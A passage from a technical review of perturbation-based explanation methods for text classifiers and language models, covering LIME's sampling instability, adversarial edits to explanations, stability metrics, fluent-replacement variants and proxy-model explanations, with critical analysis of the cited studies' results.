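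Some edits change the units that LIME scores. In a tweet that already contained "thinking", XAIFooler replaced "think" with "thinking", which then rose from fifth to first in LIME's ranking. LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so after the edit its score for "thinking" covered two occurrences instead of one. The rise does not necessarily mean the classifier used the word differently.

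### How much LIME changes on its own

Two LIME runs on the same sentence usually give different scores because they draw different masks. Suppose two words have true scores of 0.30 and 0.28, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The words then appear in the wrong order in 24% of runs, and two runs give different orders 36% of the time. Four times as many samples would halve the standard deviation and reduce the share of runs with the wrong order to 8%.

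Burger and colleagues measured this variation before testing any edits. They ran LIME with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for symptom descriptions, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews, which were much longer. They then chose 4,500 samples for reviews, 2,500 for symptom descriptions and 1,500 for tweets, because the explanations had become fairly steady at those sizes.

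The main experiment used three classifiers, with the variation on unedited text as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of top words that stayed in the top group, which had five words for reviews, three for symptoms and two for tweets.

| Texts | Classifier | Unedited text | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 83 | 84 | 75 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 83 | 80 | 72 |
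| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 82 | 78 | 72 |
| Symptoms | DistilBERT | 88 | 85 | 73 |
| Symptoms | BERT | 85 | 80 | 74 |
| Symptoms | RoBERTa | 76 | 77 | 67 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | 89 | 72 | 71 |
| Tweets | BERT | 87 | 75 | 71 |
| Tweets | RoBERTa | 93 | 79 | 78 |

In every case, XAIFooler changed LIME's explanations more than they vary on their own, but on film reviews this baseline variation was about two thirds as large as the attack's effect. Random replacements in the reviews changed the explanations little more than the baseline. In tweets, they changed the explanations almost as much as XAIFooler's search did, though they also changed the meaning more and may have replaced the top words themselves.

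The baseline is probably too lenient, because XAIFooler runs LIME on many candidate texts and keeps the most different explanation. Suppose the edits have no effect, but one LIME run in twenty loses two top words by chance. A search through 50 candidates would find at least one such run 92% of the time. A fairer baseline would rerun LIME on the unedited text as often as the search does and keep the most different result. Rerunning LIME on the edited text with new masks after the search would also remove the advantage of picking from many runs.

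In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) studied the cause of this sampling error, mostly in explanations of image classifiers. The version of LIME they studied removes each part of an image with probability 0.5 and gives a sample with $m$ parts missing a weight of $\exp(-m/\sigma^2)$. With 20 parts and $\sigma=0.25$, a typical sample has ten parts missing and a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The weighted errors are so small that LIME's penalty on large coefficients dominates the regression. All the coefficients shrink towards zero, so chance largely determines their order.

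GLIME builds the weights into the sampling. Each missing part multiplies a sample's weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, so GLIME can get the same effect by keeping each part independently with probability
$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$
and weighting all samples equally. At $\sigma=1$, it keeps 73% of the parts on average. With more than 2,000 samples and $\sigma=0.25$, two LIME explanations of the same image had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4 for their top 20 parts. GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. It was also more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews classified by DistilBERT.

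GLIME's best results may mean little, though. At $\sigma=0.25$, the formula gives each part about a one-in-nine-million chance of being removed. Even with 100 parts, only about 1% of runs with 1,024 samples would contain any edit. In the other runs, every sample is the original image, so every part gets the same coefficient and the "top 20" depends on how the software breaks ties. This would produce near-perfect agreement, and the reported Jaccard index is 0.998. At $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=5$, where GLIME regularly removes parts, the index was 0.73 and 0.66.

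In LIME's standard text software, a text missing half its words still has a weight of about 0.5, so vanishing weights are probably not the main problem and the obvious remedy is to draw more samples. Tan and colleagues show that GLIME and LIME reach the same coefficients given enough samples. Changing the sampling this way can therefore remove differences between explanations from two runs on one sentence, but not a real difference between the explanations of two sentences.

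### Larger models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, extended such tests to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They scored each word by deleting it and measuring how much the predicted class's probability fell, a method that uses no random masks. They then edited 200 texts from each of three datasets in 18 ways and recorded how often the top-scoring word changed.

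| Model | Top word changed (%) | Top word changed, same predicted class (%) | Jaccard index of top five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5 | 47.1 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 46.5 | 46.5 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 12.5 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 | 13.3 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 10.5 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3 | 7.5 | 0.89 |

The larger models' explanations were much more stable, even among texts whose predicted class stayed the same. Some of the remaining changes were unavoidable. The word-deletion edits removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so they would delete the top word itself about 12% of the time. For the four larger models, deletion changed the top word in 19.8% of cases, and these unavoidable changes account for more than half of them.

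Very confident models may also look more stable than they are. If no single deletion changes the rounded probability, every word gets an importance score of zero. Zhang and colleagues break such ties by choosing the leftmost word, which will often be the same before and after an edit. Restricting the comparison to unchanged predictions does not remove these cases.

Replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into German and back changed the top word only 2% to 3% of the time, even for BERT and RoBERTa. XAIFooler's carefully chosen synonyms had large effects, which suggests that typical rewordings do much less harm than the worst ones. But the figure is surprisingly low for back-translation, which can rewrite a whole sentence, so some of these edits may have left the text almost unchanged.

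The study tested LIME only on BERT, where the top word changed in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for word-by-word deletion on the same texts. LIME's sampling error probably accounts for part of that difference. There is still no comparable test of LIME on the larger models, which all date from 2024.

### Whether an explanation should be stable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They apply the Lipschitz ratio to the explanation instead of the model's output. If $e(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, the instability at $x$ is
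$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$
For discrete inputs, they take the neighbours $x'$ from a dataset. They use the ratio only to compare methods. In their experiments on tables and images, LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient-based methods.

Sampling error badly distorts this ratio. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input typically differ by 0.05. For a neighbour at a distance of 0.001, the ratio would be about 50 even if the model responds identically to both inputs, and taking the maximum over many neighbours makes it larger. Any test of LIME that uses this ratio should therefore first reduce the sampling error, or at least measure it.

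The main objection is that a faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the question themselves and say the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Debugging a model requires seeing everything that influenced the output, including background noise, but someone using the model to learn about the world needs the features that matter consistently, and may want explanations more stable than the model.

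If a perturbation-based attribution method fits an equal-weight surrogate using every mask, the coefficient of a word is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. If an edit changes none of these outputs by more than $\varepsilon$, each average changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and the coefficient by at most $2\varepsilon$. A change of 0.2 in a coefficient therefore means that the model's output changed by at least 0.1 on some masked version of the text, so once sampling error is gone, the instability comes from the model.

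*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a related result for SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input, and for a continuous version of LIME. For both, the Lipschitz constant of the explanation is the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. More noise lowers this constant, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood around the input.

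Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output. Their relative output stability is
$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$
where $e(x)$ contains the explanation's scores for input $x$, $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$ with the same predicted class, $h$ is the model's output before conversion to probabilities, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The numerator divides the change in each score by the original score. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability. Another version divides by the relative change in the model's hidden states.

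The two measures can rank the same edits in opposite orders. Suppose a two-word prompt has an output of 3, and its words have scores of 2 and 1. Edits A and B are each a distance of 0.1 from the original.

| | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 3 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Scores of the two words | 2 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.7 and 1.2 |
| Change in scores | | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Lipschitz ratio | | 14.4 | 3.6 |
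| Relative change in scores | | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Relative output stability | | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The explanation is four times as unstable under edit A as under edit B by the Lipschitz ratio, but five times as unstable under edit B as under edit A by the relative measure, because edit B barely changed the output.

The relative measure is fairer for edit A, where a large change in scores reflects a large change in output, but it may be misleading for edit B. If the model is additive, with an output of 0 for the empty prompt, the scores of 1.7 and 1.2 are its outputs for each word alone. These outputs changed by 0.3 and 0.2 in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancelled in the full prompt. The explanation correctly showed both changes, but they count as excessive because the measure uses only the change in output for the full prompt. Dividing by the largest change on any mask would give 0.5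 for edit A and 0.8 for edit B, removing most of the difference between the two edits.

Dividing by the original scores causes another problem for text, where many words have scores near zero. A word whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.011 has a relative change of 10 and would outweigh every other word in the table's example. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures only on tabular personal and financial data with at most a few dozen features, so their results do not show how serious this problem is for prompts.

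XAIFooler's results are open to the same objection, because the search holds the predicted class fixed but not its probability. The search would accept an edit that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, and such an edit ought to change the explanation. Comparing the model's outputs on matching masks before and after each edit would show how much of the change in ranking was justified.

### What a stability guarantee covers

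In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical guarantee for a different kind of stability. They keep the highest-scoring quarter of the words, mask the rest and record the model's prediction. They then restore a random set of up to $r$ masked words, with every such set equally likely. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same.

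Their algorithm estimates this rate from $N$ random sets. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs
$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$
At 90% probability, a margin of 0.1 takes 150 samples and a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000, regardless of the text's length. Showing with 90% confidence that at most 10% of the sets change the prediction takes only 22 samples, provided none of them changes it.

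The guarantee concerns whether the selected words still determine the prediction as other words are added back, not whether a reworded sentence would get a similar explanation. It can also hold when the explanation omits a decisive word. Suppose an explanation keeps 10 of 40 words and leaves out "not", which reverses the prediction whenever it is added back. A random set of up to four of the 30 missing words includes "not" about 13% of the time, so the stability rate is still 87%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect against worst cases of this kind.

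Stability rates give little guidance on which explanation method to use for text. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random choice of features. For RoBERTa on about 10,000 tweets, the methods' rates were much harder to tell apart.

An earlier method by Xue and colleagues does cover the worst case, but only for a smoothed model, which averages the original model's outputs over many randomly masked inputs. If the smoothed model keeps each word with probability $\lambda$, restoring a word affects only a fraction $\lambda$ of those inputs. No class probability can then change by more than $\lambda$, so the smoothed model is Lipschitz with a known constant. If its two most likely classes have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, restoring fewer than $(p_1-p_2)/(2\lambda)$ words cannot change the prediction. At $\lambda=0.25$, this limit is at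 most two words. Jin and colleagues found that such heavy smoothing considerably reduces accuracy.

They also show that smoothing multiplies the interaction among $k$ words by $\lambda^k$, which makes a model more additive. In the "not bad" example, $\lambda=0.5$ reduces the separate effects of "not" and "bad" by half, to -0.1 and -0.4, and their interaction from 1.4 to 0.35. The R² of the equal-weight surrogate rises from 0.35 to about 0.65. But the score of the full phrase falls from +0.4 to -0.15, so the smoothed model classifies praise as criticism.

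In their experiments, smoothing with $\lambda$ of 0.5 or more often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, especially for transformers. The larger drawback is the added computation. They averaged the model's outputs on 32 masked inputs to get each smoothed output, so estimating one stability rate from 150 samples would take about 4,800 model calls.

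## Deleting words or replacing them with fluent text

Deleting a word removes its contribution, but it also tends to leave an unnatural sentence. For example, deleting "the" and "was" from "The movie was bad" leaves "movie bad", which looks unlike most of the text a model has learned from. If the output then changes a lot, the missing words or the broken sentence could be responsible. Several recent methods try to separate these effects by replacing the deleted words with others, often chosen by a second language model.

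### Confident answers to fragments

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions in the dataset containing this example shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions and 81 on the full ones.

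"Broncos" scored as the least important word in "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", although the passage named a different practice site for each team. Feng and colleagues see this as a flaw in the model, because the low score correctly showed that it was ignoring the word. The scores were also unstable. In another question, removing one other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. In an additive model, removing one word would leave the other words' scores unchanged.

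Current language models also tolerate heavy cuts to their prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that prompts with solved examples could lose 65% of their characters on average without changing the content of the output. The figure was 86% for Llama-3.3-70B and 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. Such prompts are repetitive, so this is less strange than a model answering the question "did". But some words that carry little information still matter. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), removing "the" had almost no effect on question answering, while removing "a" made the answers worse.

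### Inputs unlike the training data

Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to using such inputs because the model never learned how to respond to them. Its response therefore depends partly on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers that training started from, while readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They reject the common complaint that nobody can tell whether the missing word or the strangeness of the text changed the output, because for a given trained model, removing the word did change the output.

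They also compared five ways of removing random words from the inputs of two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when they blocked the classifier's attention to the words or replaced them with a special mask token. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more. Averaging the predictions over replacements suggested by a language model often lowered it by over 10 points more, so plausible replacements may not solve the problem. In theory, this average should preserve as much accuracy as the remaining words allow, so the language model's replacements were probably poor when it had many gaps to fill.

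Hase and colleagues recommend training the model on copies of its training texts with at least half the words missing. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods, while accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that similar training made a small model's responses to damaged number sequences closer to linear. But users of a commercial model can't retrain it, and the explanation would describe the retrained model instead of the original.

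Without special training, the five language models that Garg and Beck tested often recovered the right answer from damaged prompts. Deleting words or replacing them with function words did more harm than misspelling them or inserting irrelevant sentences. A linear approximation based on a model's hidden states had roughly four to eight times as much error when the model failed to recover as when it succeeded.

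Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, counted an edited text as out-of-distribution if a model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, deleting the highest-scoring tokens from film reviews made 20% to 81% of the texts out-of-distribution, depending on which attribution method had picked the tokens. Replacing the tokens with mask tokens did so for at least 93% of the texts, and replacing them with fluent text did so for 1% to 11%.

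For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, almost no edited text counted as unusual. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign of resilience. But sentences full of mask tokens counted as unusual less often than the original sentences did, so the measure may not work for a model that has lost some of its general knowledge of language.

They then judged attribution methods by how many top-scoring tokens a rewriting model had to replace to reverse a prediction. For the instruction-tuned model on film reviews, one rewriting model had to replace an average of 40.8% of tokens when they were ranked by single-token deletion, 43.6% when ranked by KernelSHAP, and 44.8% when chosen at random. The rankings of attribution methods were similar across three rewriting models, but the rankings obtained by deleting or masking tokens agreed with few others.

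### LIME with fluent rewrites

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, keep LIME's masks and linear regression but fill the gaps:

1. Draw 20 masks.
2. For each mask, have a language model write one text that keeps the unmasked words exactly as they are and replaces the others. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5.
3. For half the masks, ask for neutral replacements that preserve the predicted class. For the other half, ask for replacements that change it. These masks favour words already thought to be important, and the instructions forbid synonyms for them.
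4. Run the classifier on the rewrites and fit a weighted linear regression. The weights reflect both shared words and similarity of meaning.

An earlier method, LLiMe, let the language model paraphrase freely. A paraphrase can change any word, so the regression cannot isolate the effect of each change. Keeping the unmasked words unchanged avoids this problem.

Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers that detect the sentiment of film reviews, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences, using 50 correctly classified texts for each task. They compared the explanations' word scores with the words that annotators considered important. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the gSMILE tests. Chance is 0.5.

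| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (deletion) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM had the highest value on every task, 34% to 135% above LIME. The larger gains are misleading because LIME was far below chance on two tasks. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.664 for hateful posts and 0.745 for ungrammatical sentences, both higher than LIME-LLM's values. On these two tasks, LIME seems to have found the important words but given them the wrong sign.

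A software default could be responsible. LIME explains class 1 unless the user chooses another class, and in the usual numbering of these datasets, class 1 means "normal" for the posts and "acceptable" for the sentences. None of the tested posts or sentences belonged to those classes. About half the film reviews belonged to class 1, which would put the result close to 0.5, as observed. SHAP is therefore a better reference for what deletion can achieve, and the gain over SHAP was 10% to 29%.

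It is also unclear who produced the reference answers. According to the main text, people annotated the film reviews and sentences, but according to the appendix, an earlier version of Claude generated the annotations and people checked them. If the appendix is right, an explainer that uses Claude may have an advantage.

### What the replacement adds

The scores depend on which model writes the replacements, even when the classifier is the same. The score for film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 was used instead of Claude, and the score for ungrammatical sentences fell to 0.544, the same as for SHAP, with Gemini 3 Flash.

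A replacement also brings in something new, which the mask does not record. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was bad" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and we want to score "was":

| Edit | New text | Probability of negative | Effect credited to "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film bad | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Neutral replacement | The film looked bad | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Reversing replacement | The film wasn't bad | 0.25 | 0.70 |

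The 0.70 comes from the added negation, but the regression's input records only that "was" is missing. If several words are missing, the regression can attribute to each of them a change that one replacement caused. Words that the reversing masks target most often are then likely to score highly, which builds the initial guess about importance into the result. The small sample makes this worse. For a text of 20 words, the regression has 21 coefficients and only 20 rewrites, so the data alone cannot determine the coefficients.

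Fluent replacement can also hide a word's real effect. A rewriting model will usually fill a gap before "Francisco" with "San", so the text stays the same and "San" scores close to zero. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Shapley values that rely on unrealistic inputs can change drastically when only the model's behaviour on those inputs changes, but values restricted to realistic inputs can be biased when features are highly correlated.

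### Comparing explanations with random words

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) investigated whether the result of testing an explanation depends on how the test removes words. The main experiments covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Basu and Chakraborty derived the explanations from attention weights and gradients, and used perturbation only to test them.

They kept the 20% of a text's tokens with the highest explanation scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. If $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction, the share of the prediction that remains after the edit is
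$$\frac{s(\text{edited text})-s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty text})}$$
They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserve a smaller share than the explanation's tokens do, so an uninformative explanation should have a win rate of about 50%.

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, which keeps 79% of the original difference from the empty text, and the win rate is 92%. Replacing the other words produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. This keeps 39% of the difference, and the win rate is 68%.

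This replacement text is no more fluent than the text left after deletion. Basu and Chakraborty present it as closer to the training data, but they compare a text with words missing to a text with random words added. The comparison shows that the type of edit matters, but it doesn't show that fluent text would give the right answer.

On four English tasks, the choice between deletion and replacement changed the win rate of attention-based explanations by up to 44 percentage points. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods gave win rates on opposite sides of 55%, the threshold for positive evidence. Most differences were much smaller, and half were below 3 points, which is comparable to the uncertainty in the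 win rates. On long film reviews, four of the seven models had higher win rates with replacement, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review damages it so badly.

The comparison with random sets also showed that some explanations were worse than chance. With deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50%, and 14 of those were for gradients. In the "gorgeous" example, the word selected using the gradient was "a".

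Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test on sentiment datasets in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. With deletion, attention's win rates ranged from 15.8% for GPT-2 in French to 82.7% for Qwen 2.5 in German. Replacing words instead of deleting them lowered DeepSeek's win rate in German from 43.2% to 12.0%. We can't use these figures to rank the languages, because the texts differ too. On English reviews translated into French, GPT-2's win rate was 37.6% instead of 15.8%. In a separate analysis in the appendix, also with attention and 20% of the tokens, they report 49.0% for GPT-2 in French.

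The wording of the instruction in the prompt can matter more than the type of edit. Across five wordings of the same request, GPT-2's win rate for attention on short film reviews ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. Switching between deletion and replacement changed each model's win rate by at most 9 points on that task.

For three language models, win rates had almost no correlation with how well the explanations matched words marked by human annotators. LIME-LLM's better agreement with annotators is therefore weak evidence that it identifies what the classifier used.

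In a test of LIME on BERT, the explanations were significantly better than random for 11.4% of short film reviews and for none of the texts in four other datasets. The zeros are weaker evidence against LIME than they seem, because with 100 random sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for 500 tests, no text can count as significant unless at least 50 texts reach that value.

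### A score for an edit

These disagreements arise because a perturbation score depends on what replaces the word. If $x_{i\to r}$ is the prompt with $r$ in place of word $i$, and $q(r)$ is the probability that the explainer chooses $r$, the simplest score of the word is
$$f(x)-\sum_r q(r)\,f(x_{i\to r})$$
With deletion, $r$ is always empty. With neutral replacement, $q$ favours words that fit the sentence and preserve its class. In "not bad", deleting "not" gives a score of 1.2. Replacing it with "hardly" might give a score near zero, and replacing it with "very" a score above 1.2. None of these scores measures the effect of "not" independently of the alternative.

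*Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the effect. An analyst who wants to know what happens when a user leaves out a word should delete it, even if that breaks the sentence, because users also write broken sentences. To learn whether an applicant's stated gender affects an answer, the analyst should replace one gender with another and keep the sentence intact. Shilpika and colleagues advise comparing attribution methods only under identical edits.

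### Perturbing reasons instead of words

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) leave the text intact and perturb the model's stated reasons. They ask a model for a probability, such as the chance that a film review is positive, along with five reasons and a weight for each. They then change the weights at random, send them back with the same text and ask for a new probability. After 50 rounds, they fit a linear regression that predicts the probability from the weights.

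This did not make the responses more linear. Across four commercial models and three tasks, LAMP's average R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 and LIME's from 0.14 to 0.46. LIME's was higher in 7 of the 12 comparisons. When a model was confident, its probability hardly moved, so both methods had little variation to explain.

LAMP predicted the models' probabilities for rewritten texts much more accurately than SHAP or LIME. Its mean squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076, compared with 0.010 to 0.246 for SHAP and 0.129 to 0.721 for LIME, and it beat SHAP in 10 of 12 comparisons and LIME in all 12. But the test favours LAMP. For each rewritten text, Chen and colleagues asked the model for a probability and a new set of weights in the same answer, then used those weights to predict the probability. The LIME and SHAP surrogates had only the words of the text. LIME also had only 50 edited texts to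 learn from, instead of its default 5,000, and a long film review can easily contain more than 50 different words.

LAMP's coefficients describe how a model adjusts its probability when told to give a reason more or less weight. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the reasons are the true causes of the original answer. A model could follow the new weights consistently even if its first answer depended on something it never listed.

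## Scoring a fixed answer and using larger units of text

gSMILE generates a new answer to every edited prompt. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied in probability, a small edit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then diverge completely. Changing how the explainer removes words does not fix this instability. An explainer avoids it by keeping the original answer and measuring how probable that answer remains under each edit. It can also remove whole sentences instead of words, which leaves fluent text and gives the regression fewer coefficients to estimate.

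### Keeping the answer

The explainer gives the model an edited prompt followed by the original answer, and records the answer's log-probability. The model can process the whole answer in one pass, whereas generating a new one takes a pass per token. The score doesn't depend on random sampling, and a near tie between two tokens no longer affects it much. In the earlier example of such a tie, the edit lowered the log-probability by only 0.015. The sign of the change also shows whether an edit made the answer more or less probable.

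The total log-probability can still hide a change in the part of an answer that matters most. Suppose an answer consists of "No" and a justification of 49 tokens. One edit lowers the probability of "No" from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers its log-probability by 2.2. The log-probability of the justification hardly changes, because the model computes it with "No" already in place. Another edit favors a slightly different style and lowers the log-probability of each of the 49 justification tokens by 0.05. This lowers the total by 2.45, so the change in style affects the score more than the reversal does. An analyst who wants to know why the model answered "No" should therefore score only "No".

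Fixed-answer scoring also requires probabilities for a text that the user supplies. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that most commercial services return at most the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, and the Claude and GPT-5 families return none.

### RoPE-LIME

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, avoid this restriction by scoring the closed model's answer with a smaller open model:

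1. Send the original prompt to the closed model once and keep its answer. They used gpt-4o-mini.
2. Make edited prompts by masking parts of the original.
3. Have the open model, Qwen-8B, compute the probabilities of the fixed answer's tokens for each edited prompt, and measure how much they change.
4. Weight each edited prompt by its similarity to the original, using a faster approximation of Word Mover's Distance. The token vectors include rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position as a rotation.
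5. Fit a weighted linear regression, take the absolute value of each coefficient, and divide by the sum of these values.

The last step discards the sign, so the scores do not show whether a word made the answer more or less probable. The measure of change in step 3 is also unclear. Picov and Goru call it a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, but their formula applies it to two single numbers. If they compared the token distributions, the measure shares a weakness with gSMILE's distance, because it is zero at the original prompt and never negative. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change, so two deletions that shift the probabilities equally in the same direction produce four times the divergence of one, while an additive model predicts twice as much. The plain change in log-probability does not have this problem.

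Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE on 50 questions from MMLU's miscellaneous category. They marked the five most influential words in each question and allowed each method 60 edited prompts.

| Method | Model that responds to the edits | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gSMILE | gpt-4o-mini | 0.431 | 0.182 | 0.368 |
| RoPE-LIME | Qwen-8B | 0.563 | 0.159 | 0.508 |

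Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. F1 measures the overlap between the selected and the marked words. If each method selected five words, gSMILE's selections included an average of 1.8 of the five marked words and RoPE-LIME's included 2.5. Five words chosen at random from a ten-word question would also include an average of 2.5 marked words.

The standard error of each mean AUROC is between 0.02 and 0.03, so gSMILE's result is probably below chance. A sign error could cause this, since gSMILE gives important words negative coefficients. Reversing its ranking would raise the mean to 0.569, slightly above RoPE-LIME's. But Picov and Goru say they used the size of the coefficients, which would rule out a sign error if they did so for both methods. Another possible cause is that deleting grammatical words changed gpt-4o-mini's wording more than deleting the words people marked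 did.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* reports an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88, but on only ten prompts. Picov and Goru's re-test used a newer model, different questions and their own labels. The small number of prompts cannot easily explain a gap of about 0.4, because the standard error for ten prompts would be about 0.06 if scores varied as much between prompts as they did in the re-test. The type of question may explain more. Most people would choose "meaning" and "life" in "What is the meaning of life?", but a trivia question can contain many plausible words, and an annotator has to choose exactly five. The re-test shows that gSMILE's high scores do not carry over to other questions, but it does not show how faithful either method is, because neither set of labels records what the models used.

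It also doesn't show that fixing the answer caused the improvement, because RoPE-LIME changed the responding model, the measured output and the distance between prompts all at once. Running gSMILE with Qwen-8B would separate the effect of the model from the effects of the other two changes.

### Whether one model can explain another

RoPE-LIME's scores describe how Qwen-8B responds to edits, so they explain gpt-4o-mini's answer only if the two models depend on the same words. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether an open model can stand in for another model in this way. They call the stand-in a surrogate, but "proxy" avoids confusion with linear surrogates.

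The experiment used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, and eleven models, five open and six reached through a hosted service. Three of the hosted models were large Llama models with public weights, and the others were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The experiment measured the log-odds of "true" against "false" for each prompt, then removed one sentence or word at a time and took the change in log-odds as its attribution. The table shows the median $r^2$, the squared correlation, across the 30 pairs of an open model and a hosted one.

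| Prompts | Unit removed | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sentence | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| All | Word | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| Both models correct | Sentence | 0.881 | 0.531 |
| Both correct, answer "true" | Sentence | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both correct, answer "false" | Sentence | 0.150 | 0.489 |

Two models can give similar predictions while depending on different parts of the prompt, and their agreement on which parts matter is especially low for single words. Two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, provide a more extreme example. On ANLI, a harder test of whether one text follows from another, their predictions had an $r^2$ of 0.840 under a set of alternative system prompts, but the shifts those prompts caused had an $r^2$ of only 0.095. These prompts rewrote the instructions rather than deleting words, but the result shows that similar outputs can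 reveal little about how models respond to an edit.

However, the contrast between predictions and attributions is partly due to how correlation works. When two models both give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, the difference between the two groups is enough to produce a high correlation. Among questions with the same answer that both models got right, agreement on predictions almost disappears, while agreement on attributions remains at about 0.5. The high correlation between predictions therefore mostly reflects that the models chose the same answers.

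Random variation does not explain the low word-level figure, because median agreement on attributions also fell among the open models, whose results were exactly repeatable, from 0.399 for sentences to 0.165 for words. RoPE-LIME's word-level test therefore used a proxy at the level where proxies agree least with their targets, though Chlenski and colleagues did not test the same pair of models.

A proxy works better on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly the proxy's answer depended on a single sentence. For the top third, the most influential passage sentence was the same for Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Chance agreement for the top third was 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. Ranking prompts by the proxy's confidence did not help.

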